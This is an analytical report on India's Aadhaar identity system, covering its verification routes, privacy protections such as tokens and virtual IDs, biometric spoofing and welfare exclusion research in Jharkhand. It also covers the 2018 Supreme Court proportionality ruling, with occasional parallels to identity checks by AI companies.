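How much a cinema learns about a customer will depend on what the credential can contain. The regulations list date of birth among its contents but don't mention a simple statement that the holder is over 18, though they let UIDAI add other items. A customer who must reveal his full date of birth to prove he is an adult shares more than the old online age check required. Newer cryptography can avoid this extra disclosure.

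By November 2026 about 300 organisations, including hotels, hospitals and education providers, had signed up to verify people this way, and people had downloaded the app nearly 75 million times (Bilkul Online's *UIDAI onboards 300 OVSEs strengthening Aadhaar offline verification* (2026)). That is about one download for every 18 living Aadhaar holders. One phone can hold five people's profiles, which the ministry presents as a convenience for families. This will help people who don't own a phone, but the relative who does may decide what to share.

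### Who learns what

The three routes leave different records behind.

| Route | Company or office | UIDAI | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Learns whether the person matched, or why not. Keeps the signed reply and a token. | Learns who checked whom, when, by what method and on what device. Keeps a log. | Can see past checks in the app. |
| e-KYC | Learns and keeps the details listed earlier, as well as the result and token. | Learns the same as for authentication, plus that it sent the details. Keeps a log. | Can see past checks in the app. |
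| Offline verification | Learns whatever the person shares. Keeps a log of the check. | Doesn't need to learn of the check. Keeps a list of registered verifiers. | Holds the signed file and can ask the company for its record. |

A bank learns very little from authenticating a customer, much less than UIDAI does. UIDAI doesn't ask for the purpose of a check, but it can often infer it from the name of the requesting entity. If a woman's record shows checks by a bank, a hospital and a ration shop, anyone who reads it can tell a good deal about what she did that month. In 2018, the Supreme Court restricted how long UIDAI could keep such records.

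Unlike online authentication, offline verification doesn't require UIDAI to know about the check, but the company may see the person's name and photograph. If governments asked AI companies to check identities online against a central register, the body running it could end up with a record of which AI services each citizen uses, and when. Many people would probably object to that more than to the AI company knowing their name.

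The privacy of offline verification also depends on UIDAI's app, because people share the credential through it and have to trust that it doesn't report where they used the credential. The 2025 regulations also let UIDAI charge companies for each offline verification. To bill them, UIDAI would need at least a count of each company's checks, though not the names of the people checked.

Companies must register with UIDAI before they can accept the new credential or the signed e-KYC file through the app. UIDAI can penalise them if they break its rules, use the system for an unlawful purpose or refuse to cooperate with an audit. The registration rule doesn't mention people who look at a printed Aadhaar letter or scan the QR code on it. The app was supposed to replace photocopying, but a landlord who files photocopies of his tenants' letters can apparently carry on without registering.

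### Virtual IDs, tokens and locks

The 2019 authentication specification describes an Aadhaar number as permanent, unique and "global", meaning that the same number works in every application. These qualities make the number useful, but also dangerous to leave in many databases. Anyone who obtains a hospital's records and a bank's records can use the number to match them and find out which patients have money.

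UIDAI's first answer was the virtual ID, a random 16-digit number that the holder can use in place of the Aadhaar number and replace whenever she likes. A shop that writes it down has a number that may soon stop working. But the holder has to know that virtual IDs exist, create one and remember to use it.

The pensioner doesn't have to do anything to get a token. Whenever a company authenticates someone, UIDAI's reply includes a code that is always the same for that person at that company but different at every other company. The pensioner's token might be "K7…" at her bank and "Q2…" at her insurer. Each can recognise her when she returns, but a thief who stole both customer lists couldn't use the tokens to match her entries.

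The thief could still match them by name, date of birth and address if both companies had used e-KYC. Tokens therefore give strong protection only when companies collect little else about their customers. UIDAI can connect all of a person's tokens because it generates them.

Some requesting entities also keep the full number. UIDAI divides requesting entities into "global" bodies, which may receive and store all 12 digits because of the laws that govern them, and "local" bodies, which get only the last four digits and must use the token. Two global bodies can still join their records as easily as before. In August 2019, UIDAI still described this division as not fully in effect.

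Tokens are probably the most useful part of Aadhaar for AI companies to copy. If a banned user's authentications always returned the same token, the developer could block that token without knowing the user's national identity number or even their name.

The drawback is that a second developer would receive a different token for the same man. If one company banned him, he could sign up with another, and the two companies couldn't detect this by comparing tokens. A shared token would solve the problem, but it would also let the companies combine their data on everyone else. Aadhaar's design favours privacy here, and whoever designs a scheme for AI would have to decide whether to do the same.

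Offline verification has a related weakness, which is that a developer that asked only for an age could not tell when two accounts belonged to one person. The 2025 regulations don't list a token among the contents of the new credential. They do list the last four digits of the Aadhaar number, but with 1.34 billion living holders, about 134,000 people share each four-digit ending. The developer could also ask for the name and photograph, but that would sacrifice much of the privacy that made the offline route attractive.

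Aadhaar holders can also block some kinds of authentication. If a holder locks her biometrics, UIDAI refuses any request that uses them, even if the fingerprint is genuine. If she locks her Aadhaar number, UIDAI refuses requests that use the number but still accepts her virtual ID, which she must create before locking the number.

Bilkul Online reports 46 million biometric locks and unlocks through the new app, but 361,000 locks and unlocks of the Aadhaar number. These figures count transactions, so a person who unlocks her biometrics for a bank visit and locks them afterwards adds two. They don't show how many people have their biometrics locked now. They suggest that people use a lock far more when they can turn it on and off with one tap than when they must first create another number.

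### Leaks outside the central repository

The encryption protects data on its way to UIDAI, but not the copies that other organisations already hold. *ID systems analysed*, a case study by the campaign group Privacy International, points to a list of almost 40 breaches between February 2017 and May 2018. In some, Aadhaar numbers leaked together with information about people's pregnancies, religion, caste or bank accounts.

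The leaked files that contained religion, caste and medical history probably belonged to other bodies, such as welfare or health departments, which had added Aadhaar numbers to their own databases. The Aadhaar Act keeps this information out of UIDAI's demographic records. If the files did come from other bodies, nobody would have needed to break into the central repository to get them.

This doesn't prove that the repository has always been secure, but it does mean that "Aadhaar leak" can refer to two very different events. If someone stole fingerprints from the central repository, the victims couldn't replace them, and the theft could affect every service that accepts a print. A welfare office that exposes a list of names and Aadhaar numbers hasn't lost anyone's fingerprints, but it may have exposed facts more sensitive than anything UIDAI holds. Because the numbers are permanent, other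 people can also use them to link the list to later leaks.

UIDAI has limited power over files of copied Aadhaar numbers. In UIDAI's *Aadhaar Technology & Architecture* (2014), its then chairman, Nandan Nilekani, wrote that India had no digital privacy laws and that UIDAI had therefore set its own standards. UIDAI could impose those standards on bodies that wanted a licence, but it had much less power over an office that had copied the numbers from application forms.

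In its statement on the 2026 app, the ministry says that verifiers who use it won't store Aadhaar numbers. That should reduce the number of new copies, but it doesn't remove those already in old databases. Tokens have the same limitation, though they would have made the leaked lists much harder to combine if every office had used them from the beginning.

Privacy International also complains that it could find no public information about how Aadhaar encrypts data. That is too harsh for authentication, because UIDAI's 2019 specification names the algorithms and key lengths. The criticism has more force for the repository itself, since outsiders know much less about who can see the stored records than about how a fingerprint gets to UIDAI.

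Encryption also doesn't prevent misuse by people who have permission to read the data. Even when the software works as UIDAI intended, an employee who can look up names and addresses for her job can sell them, and a company that has opened an e-KYC record can use it for something the customer never agreed to.

### Consent and copied fingerprints

UIDAI designed e-KYC to stop one kind of misuse, in which someone takes a fingerprint that a customer gave for a yes-or-no check and uses it later to obtain the customer's details. For each request, the company's software must calculate a hash of the time, the consent field and the selected options, and the fingerprint reader includes this hash in the encrypted data when it captures the print.

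The hash doesn't cover why the company wants the customer's details. Suppose a phone company takes a customer's fingerprint to activate a SIM card. The reply contains the same details that a payments business needs to open an account. If the phone company opened a payments account for him without asking, UIDAI's log would show a successful e-KYC with a Y in the consent field, just as if he had agreed to both the SIM and the account. His authentication history wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it would show one check by a phone company on the day he bought the SIM.

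The new app improves on this, because the customer can see which details the company wants before he shares them. It would be safer still if the request included the purpose, the customer saw it on his own phone, and UIDAI or the app signed it along with the details. A dishonest company could still ignore the stated purpose, but the signed record would then be evidence against it. AI companies that check identities will face the same issue, because a user who uploads a passport to unlock a cybersecurity tool hasn't necessarily agreed to let the company use it for advertising or to train a face-recognition model.

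A copied fingerprint can be used without its owner's consent. Fingerprints are hard to keep secret because people leave them on whatever they touch, and they can't be changed after a theft. Koner and colleagues describe the system as a target for criminals who use fake biometrics to create duplicate identities and to authenticate as someone else. Where approval requires only a fingerprint and a number, a good copy of the print and a leaked number may be enough.

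UIDAI's main defence against fake fingerprints is software that checks for signs of a fake. The high detection rate given earlier comes from images taken on the large scanners at enrolment centres, and may not hold for the small single-finger readers that shops and banks use. A criminal also has a better chance with a reader he controls than in front of an enrolment operator, who might notice a film of silicone on his fingertip.

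UIDAI's face detector looks for printed photographs, photographs with the eyes cut out and real eyes behind them, photographs bent to imitate a curved face, and replayed video. It catches 99.5 per cent of these and wrongly rejects 0.5 per cent of live faces. For irises, the figures are 99 per cent and 1 per cent.

These are good results, but a criminal who fails can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of getting past the detector, a hundred attempts would give him about a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a fake that fails once will usually fail again, and UIDAI can block a device that produces too many errors or requests. UIDAI could also make the detector stricter, but that would turn away more genuine people. At 100 million checks a day, a false rejection rate of 0.5 per cent would already stop about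 500,000 genuine attempts a day.

Asking for a second factor would help more. The 2019 specification advises requesting entities to choose their checks based on the transaction's risk, and suggests combining a biometric with a one-time code. Someone with a copied fingerprint would then also need the victim's phone. But the pensioner at the bank counter would need a phone too, and she may not own one.

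## Who was wrongly refused: authentication failures in welfare

Most of the evidence on how often people are wrongly refused services because of Aadhaar comes from the Public Distribution System, through which about 800 million Indians buy subsidised grain at local ration shops. In shops that use Aadhaar, a household member typically has to match a fingerprint every month before the dealer hands over the grain.

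### Ways to lose a ration

*State of Aadhaar* (Totapally, Sonderegger and colleagues, 2019) estimates from a survey of nearly 148,000 households that 102 million people had no Aadhaar number, about three-quarters of them children. Thirty per cent of homeless people and 27 per cent of people who identify as third gender had no number, and most of those without one wanted it. Only 10 per cent of homeless people without Aadhaar had a ration card, compared with 40 per cent of those with it. Some of that gap is probably because people who lack other papers find it hard to get either document.

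Other people have an Aadhaar number that nobody has linked to their benefit. Before a shop can check a fingerprint, the state has to record which Aadhaar numbers belong to each ration card. The Quint reports that in October 2016 Khunti district, in the eastern state of Jharkhand, stopped paying pensions to people who had not linked theirs. Another Jharkhand resident, Asha Devi Gozu, lost her pension because of a typing error on her Aadhaar card.

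The check can also fail. The Center for Global Development explains that the fingerprint may not match, the connection may drop, or an overloaded server may take too long to reply. And officials can cancel a real household's ration card as fake.

UIDAI's failure statistics cover only some wrongful refusals. Someone without an Aadhaar number never makes an authentication request, and a request from a shop with no signal may never reach UIDAI. *Aadhaar Failures*, a note classifying these problems, criticizes the government for releasing little data on them. Researchers have therefore had to survey households.

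### The Jharkhand experiment

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Jharkhand. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) covers 132 blocks (subdivisions of a district) in ten districts. Fingerprint checks became compulsory first in 87 randomly chosen blocks. The other 45 continued without them until May 2017 and served as the comparison group.

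They surveyed households in early 2017 to find out how much grain reached them. Leakage is the difference between that amount and what the government sent to the shops. In the blocks without fingerprint checks it was about 20 per cent, and at most 3 per cent of ration cards were fake. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi point out in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that leakage in Jharkhand had been 80 to 85 per cent in the 2000s, so the state had already made most of its progress without biometrics.

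Fingerprint checks didn't reduce leakage, but they made rations take more time, money and trouble to collect, and they cut some people off. Vulnerable groups suffered most. Shops had no fingerprint to check for households with no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card, and these households tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste than other cardholders.

Two things probably kept leakage from falling. First, many dealers stole by giving customers less grain than they were owed, a practice called *katauti*. A fingerprint shows that a customer came to the shop, but not that she left with her full 25 kilograms. Second, the government still sent each shop grain according to how many ration cards it served, so if a customer's fingerprint failed and she went home with nothing, the dealer could keep her share.

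In July 2017 the state began to use the new electronic records to decide how much grain to send, a reform it called reconciliation. It subtracted any grain that the records showed a dealer hadn't handed out from his next month's shipment, including grain left over from before the reform. By the end of June, the average dealer in the 87 early blocks should have had 7.7 tonnes left over, about a month's supply. The state told many dealers to distribute their stocks before they got any more, but many no longer had the grain.

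Deliveries in the early blocks fell by about 38 per cent on average. In the first month, an additional 1.6 million people, or 13 per cent of beneficiaries, got no ration. Over four months, 49 per cent of the reduction in deliveries came from what households received, and the rest from leakage. Dealers and cardholders complained, and the state suspended the reform. It tried again in August 2018, after the study had ended.

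Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell, but that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. Drèze and colleagues reject the claim that corruption fell. They argue that the state had briefly recovered grain stolen earlier, and that by the fourth month leakage was above its previous trend while households were still getting less. They also object to presenting the result as experimental. Reconciliation began everywhere at once, so Muralidharan and colleagues had to compare what happened with a projection of earlier trends.

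Muralidharan and colleagues think a fresh start, without charging dealers for old stocks, could have cut leakage without hurting households. They cite the milder disruption in the 45 later blocks, where dealers had only two months to build up missing grain. Drèze and colleagues call this speculative. In a reply under the same title, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar defended their methods and their reading of the results.

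Both sides accept the randomised finding that fingerprint checks alone caused hardship and did not reduce leakage. The case for reconciliation is weaker, though a dealer would plausibly steal less if the state stopped replacing what he stole. But reconciliation also gave dealers a reason to be stricter. Drèze and colleagues describe Olasi, a widow who lives alone and whose fingerprints may be too rough to match. Her dealer could afford to give her rice anyway when the state was going to replace it, but he would lose money by doing so once the state deducted every kilogram given out without a matching fingerprint.

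### Who the other figures count

Drèze and Khera had reached a similar view of the fingerprint checks in June 2017, when they and two colleagues surveyed 890 randomly chosen households in 32 Jharkhand villages. They asked how much grain each household had received in May 2017 and just before the new system began. Khera told The Wire that the two amounts were the same in most cases. The sample was small, but the randomised trial later supported the survey's main conclusion.

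Other field evidence from Jharkhand is more alarming. An article published by AIDWA, a women's organisation, describes a random sample of 18 villages with compulsory fingerprint checks. Official records showed that 37 per cent of cardholders in these villages had been unable to buy their ration in the previous month, and a household survey found 36 per cent. In Ranchi district the figure stayed around 20 per cent. These figures count ration cards rather than attempts and include everyone who went without for any reason, so they can't show how many people Aadhaar excluded.

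The problem was milder nationally in 2019. Totapally and colleagues, who worked for the consultancy Dalberg, also interviewed 19,209 people in depth. About 5 per cent of ration users had a biometric failure the last time they tried to collect their grain. A third of these, or 1.5 per cent of all ration users, went home without it. If that rate held across the ration system, about 12 million people would be affected. But 22 per cent of users had failed to get their ration on their last attempt, so most refusals had other causes.

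Across welfare as a whole, Aadhaar problems also excluded fewer people than other problems did. They had kept 2.5 per cent of respondents out of a ration, pension or public-works scheme altogether, while other problems had kept out 22 per cent. About a third of those excluded by Aadhaar problems had lost a benefit they previously received. Moneylife's *20 lakh people from 3 states denied ration due to #Aadhaar* describes an earlier survey, for 2017–18, which estimated that Aadhaar-related problems deprived two million people in three states of their rations each month. The survey found that ordinary shortages and absent dealers excluded many more.

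These surveys depend on people knowing why they got nothing. Among pensioners in the 2019 survey, 19 per cent hadn't received their last expected payment. Only 0.5 per cent blamed Aadhaar and 5.7 per cent blamed something else, so the other 13 per cent or so couldn't give a reason. The Aadhaar figure for pensions is probably too low, though nobody knows by how much. Drèze and colleagues also report that some dealers tell customers their fingerprint has failed when it hasn't.

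UIDAI gave the Supreme Court of India its own figures on authentication failures in 2018. A table in the court's *Justice K.S.Puttaswamy(Retd) vs Union Of India* (2018) shows that fingerprint authentication had failed for 37 million of the 616 million Aadhaar numbers used in it (6.00 per cent), and iris authentication for 0.93 million of 10.9 million (8.54 per cent). The table's headings refer to unique numbers, which means people, but Firstpost's *On Day 23 of the Aadhaar case* reported the same figures as failed transactions. Even if the figures count people, the table doesn't show whether someone who failed once and then succeeded counts as a failure.

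The Quint's *Aadhaar Authentication for Govt Services Fails 12% of Time* (2018) reported a worse figure for government services, taken from a slide in UIDAI's presentation to the court. The success rate had fallen from 96.4 per cent in 2013 to 88 per cent in 2018. UIDAI's chief executive, Ajay Bhushan Pandey, said the agency counted an authentication as a success even if it came after several failures on the same day. If so, the 12 per cent were mostly people who still hadn't got through by the end of the day, which is much more serious than 12 per cent of attempts failing.

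According to Frontline's *Regime of rejection*, the court's majority judgment used a failure rate of 0.232 per cent, about a twenty-sixth of the 6 per cent in UIDAI's table.

| Source | Who or what it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| UIDAI's table in Supreme Court of India, fingerprints | People who had used fingerprint authentication | 6.00% failed |
| UIDAI's table in Supreme Court of India, irises | People who had used iris authentication | 8.54% failed |
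| UIDAI's slide, reported by The Quint | Authentications for government services, apparently after same-day retries | 12% failed |
| Totapally and colleagues, rations | Ration users, on their last attempt to collect | 1.5% had a biometric failure and got nothing |
| AIDWA, 18 villages | Ration cards over one month | 36–37% got nothing, for any reason |

Pandey's own record shows why the unit of counting matters. The Quint's *UIDAI CEO Tries to Authenticate His Aadhaar, 19% of Attempts Fail* (2018) found in his court documents that five of his 26 attempts had failed, including his only biometric one. His failure rate was 19 per cent by attempts. It would be 100 per cent if we counted people who had ever failed, and presumably zero if we counted people who lost a benefit.

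### From a failed attempt to a refusal

Totapally and colleagues found that 27 per cent of people who had used biometrics in their latest Aadhaar check failed on the first attempt. If every attempt were independent and had the same chance of failure, f, the share of people still refused after k attempts would be f^k. Out of 1,000 people, 270 would be refused after one attempt, 73 after two and 20 after three.

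If the same 270 people failed every time, all 270 would be refused however often they tried. The first-attempt failure rate is 27 per cent in both cases, but more than 13 times as many people would be refused after three attempts in this one.

The survey suggests that the second case is closer to what happened. People made 1.4 attempts on average, so those who failed the first time made about 2.5 in all. If failures had been independent, between 20 and 73 of the 1,000 people would have been left without a match. But 16 per cent of people said their fingerprints never went through, which would be 160 of the 1,000.

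A simple model can reproduce this. Let a share h of people always fail, and let everyone else fail each attempt with probability q. For the model to match the survey after one attempt and after three:

h + (1 − h)q = 0.27

h + (1 − h)q³ = 0.16

The solution is about 0.158 for h, the share of people who always fail, and about 0.13 for q, the chance that anyone else fails a given attempt. Of the 160 people refused, about 158 would always fail and only two would have failed by chance, so a fourth attempt would help almost none of them.

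Authentication can fail repeatedly in one visit because the user's fingers are worn or because the reader is broken, and the two causes have very different effects over a year. Among ration users, 1.5 per cent had a biometric failure and got nothing. If a random 1.5 per cent lost out each month, about 17 per cent of users would miss at least one ration in a year, but few would miss more than one. If it were the same people every month, 1.5 per cent would get no subsidised grain all year.

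The second pattern is probably common, because bad fingerprints tend to stay bad. A 2012 study for UIDAI, quoted in the Supreme Court of India text, found that fingerprints could authenticate 98.13 per cent of people in a rural sample. If the other 1.87 per cent were typical of today's living Aadhaar holders, about 25 million people would fail. UIDAI also conceded to the court that people over 70 had slightly higher fingerprint failure rates, according to Identity Week's *UIDAI denies age is a factor in authentication*. Someone who lives alone, such as a widow, can't send another household member whose prints may work better.

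According to Bar and Bench (2018), UIDAI told the court that its one-to-one matching is "not probabilistic" and blamed failures on badly captured biometrics or impostors. The matching is probabilistic, because two scans of the same finger are never identical and any threshold will reject some genuine prints.

### Savings

The government argues that some failures are acceptable because Aadhaar removes false recipients and so leaves more money for real ones. On 11 September 2017, Jharkhand announced that it had used Aadhaar to cancel more than 1.1 million fake ration cards. Jean Drèze told The Caravan that the figure was wrong and that the state later retracted it. He said some of the cancellations were routine, as when a joint household splits and each new household gets its own card. Others, he said, hit families who had failed to link their cards through no fault of their own. He called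 most of the recent claims of Aadhaar savings "government-sponsored propaganda".

The Jharkhand researchers could check who had held the cancelled cards. In the ten districts they studied, the state cancelled 6 per cent of ration cards between October 2016 and May 2018. The Wire reports that close to 88 per cent of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households. Some of those households may have been ineligible for rations, but Drèze and colleagues think few were, because most rural households in Jharkhand qualify.

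This greatly changes any estimate of savings. Suppose a state cancels 1,000 cards, each worth 25 kilograms of grain a month, and reports a monthly saving of 25 tonnes. If 88 per cent of the cards belonged to real households, only three tonnes came from cards with no real household behind them. The state kept the other 22 tonnes from people it was supposed to feed. Reconciliation has the same problem, since nearly half of the grain the state held back came out of households' rations.

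Drèze and colleagues describe the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger. The state had cancelled the family's ration card, among others, without telling the holders why.

Aadhaar could save much more in a state with many fake cards than in Jharkhand, which had few to begin with. In the 2019 survey, 80 per cent of people who received rations, pensions or public-works jobs said Aadhaar had made the benefit more reliable, and 28 per cent of ration users with Aadhaar had used more than one shop, which biometric checks make easier. Omidyar Network India, which invests in digital identity businesses, paid for the survey, but the researchers published their data and also reported the exclusions.

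Two-thirds of the people who had lost a service because of Aadhaar were still satisfied with the system, so high satisfaction doesn't show that exclusion is harmless. Some of them may have been like Prashant, a driver in Bangalore whose rations were late or missing every four or five months because of biometric problems. He told interviewers that people "can't fight over every small thing".

### What happens after a failure

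UIDAI mainly argued in court that a person whose authentication fails doesn't necessarily lose the benefit. Its regulations require an organization that requests authentication to have another way of identifying people, and a government circular of December 2017 set out several. Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Unstarred Questions* (2020) records that the circular suggested iris scanners alongside fingerprint readers "wherever feasible". Other options included a one-time code sent to the person's phone and the signed QR code on the Aadhaar letter. The Supreme Court also ruled that no deserving person should lose a benefit because authentication failed.

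UIDAI didn't know how often these fallbacks worked. Pandey told the court that it had no data on denials of service. It also had no failure rates for individual states, because it didn't track where authentications took place, according to The Morung Express' *No denial of service, subsidy in case of biometric authentication failure*.

The surveys suggest that the technical fallbacks often failed. About two-thirds of people whose fingerprints didn't work for rations or pensions couldn't authenticate in any other way. One reason is that one-time codes are sent to the phone number on a person's Aadhaar record, and only 39 per cent of adult holders had a correct number there. *Aadhaar enabled Public Distribution System in Delhi* (Singh and Chhatre, 2018) found that authentication in Delhi's ration shops failed 18 per cent of the time with one-time codes, 2 per cent with irises and 0.5 per cent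 with fingerprints. Only 1.3 per cent of Delhi's active ration cards failed authentication in the month studied, so fingerprint checks can work much better than they did in Jharkhand.

Yet about two-thirds of ration users with a biometric failure still got their grain. Many of them must have got it without passing any electronic check, perhaps through a paper procedure or because the dealer knew them. This human fallback seems to have protected at least as many people as the technical fallbacks. It also makes the system less secure, because a dishonest dealer can claim that a fingerprint failed and record a sale that never happened.

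The Center for Global Development notes that states followed the fallback rules unevenly, with Jharkhand apparently among the worse ones. Governance Now's *Aadhaar disruption claims another life* describes a Jharkhand family that received none of its monthly 25-kilogram ration between October and December 2017. In October, the shop's machine had failed to match the fingerprint of Usha Devi, one of the adults. The rules already required the shop to offer her an alternative.

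Pandey attributed such cases to local administrators, and he was partly right, but a national authority that lets thousands of local offices depend on its check can expect some of them to handle failures badly. Drèze and colleagues prefer smart cards for ration shops. Bansal (2018) compares Aadhaar favourably with smart cards in *Aadhaar authentication failure in Supreme Court is a fake issue*, an article that UIDAI republished on its website. Bansal objects that earlier smart-card schemes stored millions of customers' biometrics in formats that only the vendors could use. That is a fair criticism of those schemes, but it doesn't solve the problem of shops with no signal.

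Governments could also check fingerprints less often. *Alternatives to Aadhaar based Biometrics in the Public Distribution System* (2019) argues that most of the benefit comes from using biometrics once, when a household registers, and that shops needn't check them at every sale. A single check can still catch duplicate registrations, and a failure at that stage leaves time to fix the problem before anyone needs food. But dealers could then more easily record sales that never happened. AI companies face a similar choice about whether to verify users once at sign-up or at every login.

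### Better fingerprint matching

UIDAI has since improved its fingerprint matching. Koner and colleagues report that it now combines the neural network from its new search software with a vendor's matching software, and that this roughly halves authentication failures compared with the vendor's software alone. They say the gains are largest for elderly people and manual workers, who were the most likely to fail before.

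The paper doesn't give the failure rate before or after the change, but its other numbers allow a rough guess. It reports that the change produces "millions" of extra successful transactions a day, on a base of more than 50 million. If "millions" means at least two million, the failure rate fell by about four percentage points, from roughly 8 per cent to 4 per cent. In a laboratory test, the new network on its own failed to match 3 per cent of genuine fingerprints when set to accept one stranger in 10,000, which is in the same range.

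Face matching did better in the same test, failing to match only 0.5 per cent of genuine users, though it is a poor way to search a large register. It may now be the best fallback for people with worn fingers. Unlike a one-time code, it doesn't require them to own a phone, as long as the shop has a camera.

It is less clear how many fewer people lose their rations. The improved software may mostly help people who used to succeed on a second attempt, which would save them time but prevent few refusals, or it may read prints that never matched before, which could prevent many. The larger gains among labourers and the elderly suggest that it reads at least some of these prints, but to find out, UIDAI would have to count the people who never get through rather than failed transactions.

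## The 2018 Supreme Court judgment and private use since then

UIDAI gave the Supreme Court its failure figures in a much larger case about whether Aadhaar was constitutional. The petitioners argued, among other things, that Aadhaar violated their privacy. The judges first had to decide whether the Indian constitution, which doesn't mention privacy, protects it.

On 24 August 2017, nine judges of India's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the constitution protects a right to privacy. Tomlinson (2017), in *Case Law, India*, called the 547-page decision a landmark that would probably lead to challenges against many other Indian laws. The right covers a person's body, personal information and personal choices. A government can limit it only if the limit is authorised by law, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim.

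On 26 September 2018, five judges applied these conditions to Aadhaar. Justice A. K. Sikri wrote for himself and two others. Justice Ashok Bhushan agreed with most of their conclusions in a separate opinion, and Justice D. Y. Chandrachud dissented.

### The proportionality test

The official report of *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018) sets out the Supreme Court of India majority's four-part test for measures that limit a right. Such a measure must have a legitimate goal and be a suitable way of reaching it. There must be no equally effective alternative that restricts the right less, and the measure must not disproportionately affect the person whose right it limits.

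The goal was the easy part. All five judges accepted that getting welfare benefits to the right people is a legitimate aim.

The majority found Aadhaar suitable because a person who has to prove her identity can't easily collect someone else's benefit. A fingerprint check does make that fraud harder, but it doesn't stop dealers from giving real customers less than they were owed, as many did in Jharkhand.

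The majority's reasoning looks weakest on the third part, necessity. The official summary covers it in one sentence, stating that past malpractice showed no less restrictive measure could achieve the same purpose. Smart cards and a single biometric check when a household registers were obvious alternatives to consider. Chandrachud thought the government had to show that less intrusive methods wouldn't work, and that it had failed to do so. The burden of proof matters a lot here because nobody had tested the alternatives at anything like Aadhaar's scale.

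The majority did the final balancing twice. It first asked whether people could reasonably expect to keep this information private, and concluded that UIDAI collected very little and that people routinely give their name, address and date of birth to others. It then weighed a poor person's privacy against the same person's right to food, shelter and work, and decided that Aadhaar helped her dignity more than it harmed it. But the second comparison assumes that she would lose the food without Aadhaar. If some other check could have protected her rations just as well, she didn't have to give up that privacy to get them.

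### What the judges allowed

The judges reached different results for different uses of Aadhaar, and the legal basis of each use mattered a great deal.

| Use of Aadhaar | Legal basis | What the majority did |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare benefits | Section 7 of the Aadhaar Act | Upheld it |
| Linking to a taxpayer's number | Section 139AA of the Income Tax Act | Upheld it |
| Linking to every bank account | A rule under the money-laundering law | Struck it down as disproportionate |
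| Linking to every mobile number | A telecom department circular | Struck it down because a circular is not a law |
| Checks by companies under a contract | Part of Section 57 of the Aadhaar Act | Struck it down because a contract is not a law |
| Archiving UIDAI's authentication records for five years | UIDAI's regulations | Struck it down and set a six-month limit |
| Keeping metadata about each authentication | UIDAI's regulations | Struck it down |
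| Disclosing records for national security on a joint secretary's order | Section 33(2) of the Aadhaar Act | Struck it down and asked for a more senior officer, preferably with a judge |

The Court ruled differently on the tax and bank measures even though the government defended both as ways to stop financial crime. For tax, Parliament had passed a specific provision with the narrow purpose of finding people who held more than one taxpayer number, a task well suited to deduplication. Taxpayers had also already given the government much of the same information.

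The requirement for bank accounts came from a rule the government had written under the money-laundering law. It applied to existing accounts as well as new ones, and anyone who didn't comply would lose access to their money. The majority considered this a deprivation of property. Chandrachud also rejected the rule, partly because it treated every customer as a potential money launderer, whatever their business or the size of their transactions.

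Bhushan alone would have kept the rule. He argued that customers had to give the number only once, that the money remained theirs, and that the rule would expose shell companies with dummy directors. The last argument is weak, because a dummy director can have a genuine Aadhaar number.

All five judges rejected compulsory linking of SIM cards to Aadhaar. Four did so because the telecom department had imposed it by circular, in March 2017. Chandrachud also found it disproportionate, and would have made phone companies delete the Aadhaar data they had collected.

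The majority limited the use of Aadhaar even for welfare. Governments may require it only for welfare benefits, and a retired civil servant's pension doesn't count because she earned it. Neither schools nor the bodies that run national entrance exams can require Aadhaar from applicants. Governments can't deny a child benefits for lacking an Aadhaar number, and people whose parents enrolled them can leave the system when they become adults.

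The judgment shortened the time UIDAI could keep authentication records, which matters to anyone worried about tracking. UIDAI's regulations had let it keep the records for six months and then archive them for another five years. The majority saw no reason for the archive, and allowed storage beyond six months only if a court or a pending dispute required it.

The ruling is less clear about records held outside UIDAI. Requesting entities and the companies that carry their requests could keep their own logs for two years and archive them for five more. The official summary mentions this, but in it the Court orders changes only to the regulations on UIDAI's records. A bank's log is less revealing than UIDAI's because it covers only that bank's checks, though the bank also knows what each check was for.

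### Why companies lost access

Section 57 of the original Act let the state, a company or any other person use Aadhaar to establish someone's identity "for any purpose", whether under a law or a contract. For example, a gym could have required an Aadhaar check in its membership terms.

The majority considered "any purpose" too open to misuse, and read the words to mean a purpose backed by a law that courts could review. A contract between a company and its customer isn't a law, so checks made under one failed the first condition of the 2017 ruling. A company couldn't have fixed this with better security or a clearer consent form.

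The majority also worried that the section would let companies exploit people's biometric and personal details commercially under what it called a "purported agreement" with the customer. Chandrachud went further, warning that companies could profile people, predict their preferences and even influence how they vote. A phone company that used a SIM check to open a payments account without asking the customer would be a milder example of such misuse.

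The majority didn't make clear whether it objected to all private use of Aadhaar or only to private use under a contract. The official summary says that the unconstitutional part let companies and individuals seek authentication, "that too on the basis of a contract". The words "that too" suggest that private use was already a problem and that the contract made it worse. But Bhushan wrote that courts should apply the usual test to any other law that permitted the use of Aadhaar, which implies that some private use could pass. Parliament later acted on the more permissive view.

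### Chandrachud's dissent

Chandrachud would have struck down the entire Act, partly because the government had passed it as a Money Bill, which the upper house of Parliament can't block. A Money Bill may contain only provisions on matters like taxation and public spending. Chandrachud thought the Act plainly went beyond public spending because it also created a national identity number that people could use for any purpose. The majority answered that the welfare provision was the core of the Act.

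Chandrachud's privacy argument was mainly about what happens when many organisations hold the same number. The majority relied on the fact that UIDAI doesn't learn the purpose of a check and that the law forbids merging separate databases. Chandrachud replied that once Aadhaar numbers are in every database, they link those databases, and anyone with access can reconstruct a person's life. His argument is stronger, because a legal ban doesn't stop anyone from combining leaked lists.

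The judges also disagreed about whether UIDAI can tell where a check takes place. The majority accepted UIDAI's statement that it receives a code for the device but no internet address or GPS position. Chandrachud believed that the stored metadata included an internet address that someone could use to trace the location. UIDAI may have been right about what it received at the time, but a device code can also reveal a location if the device stays in one bank branch and someone knows which branch.

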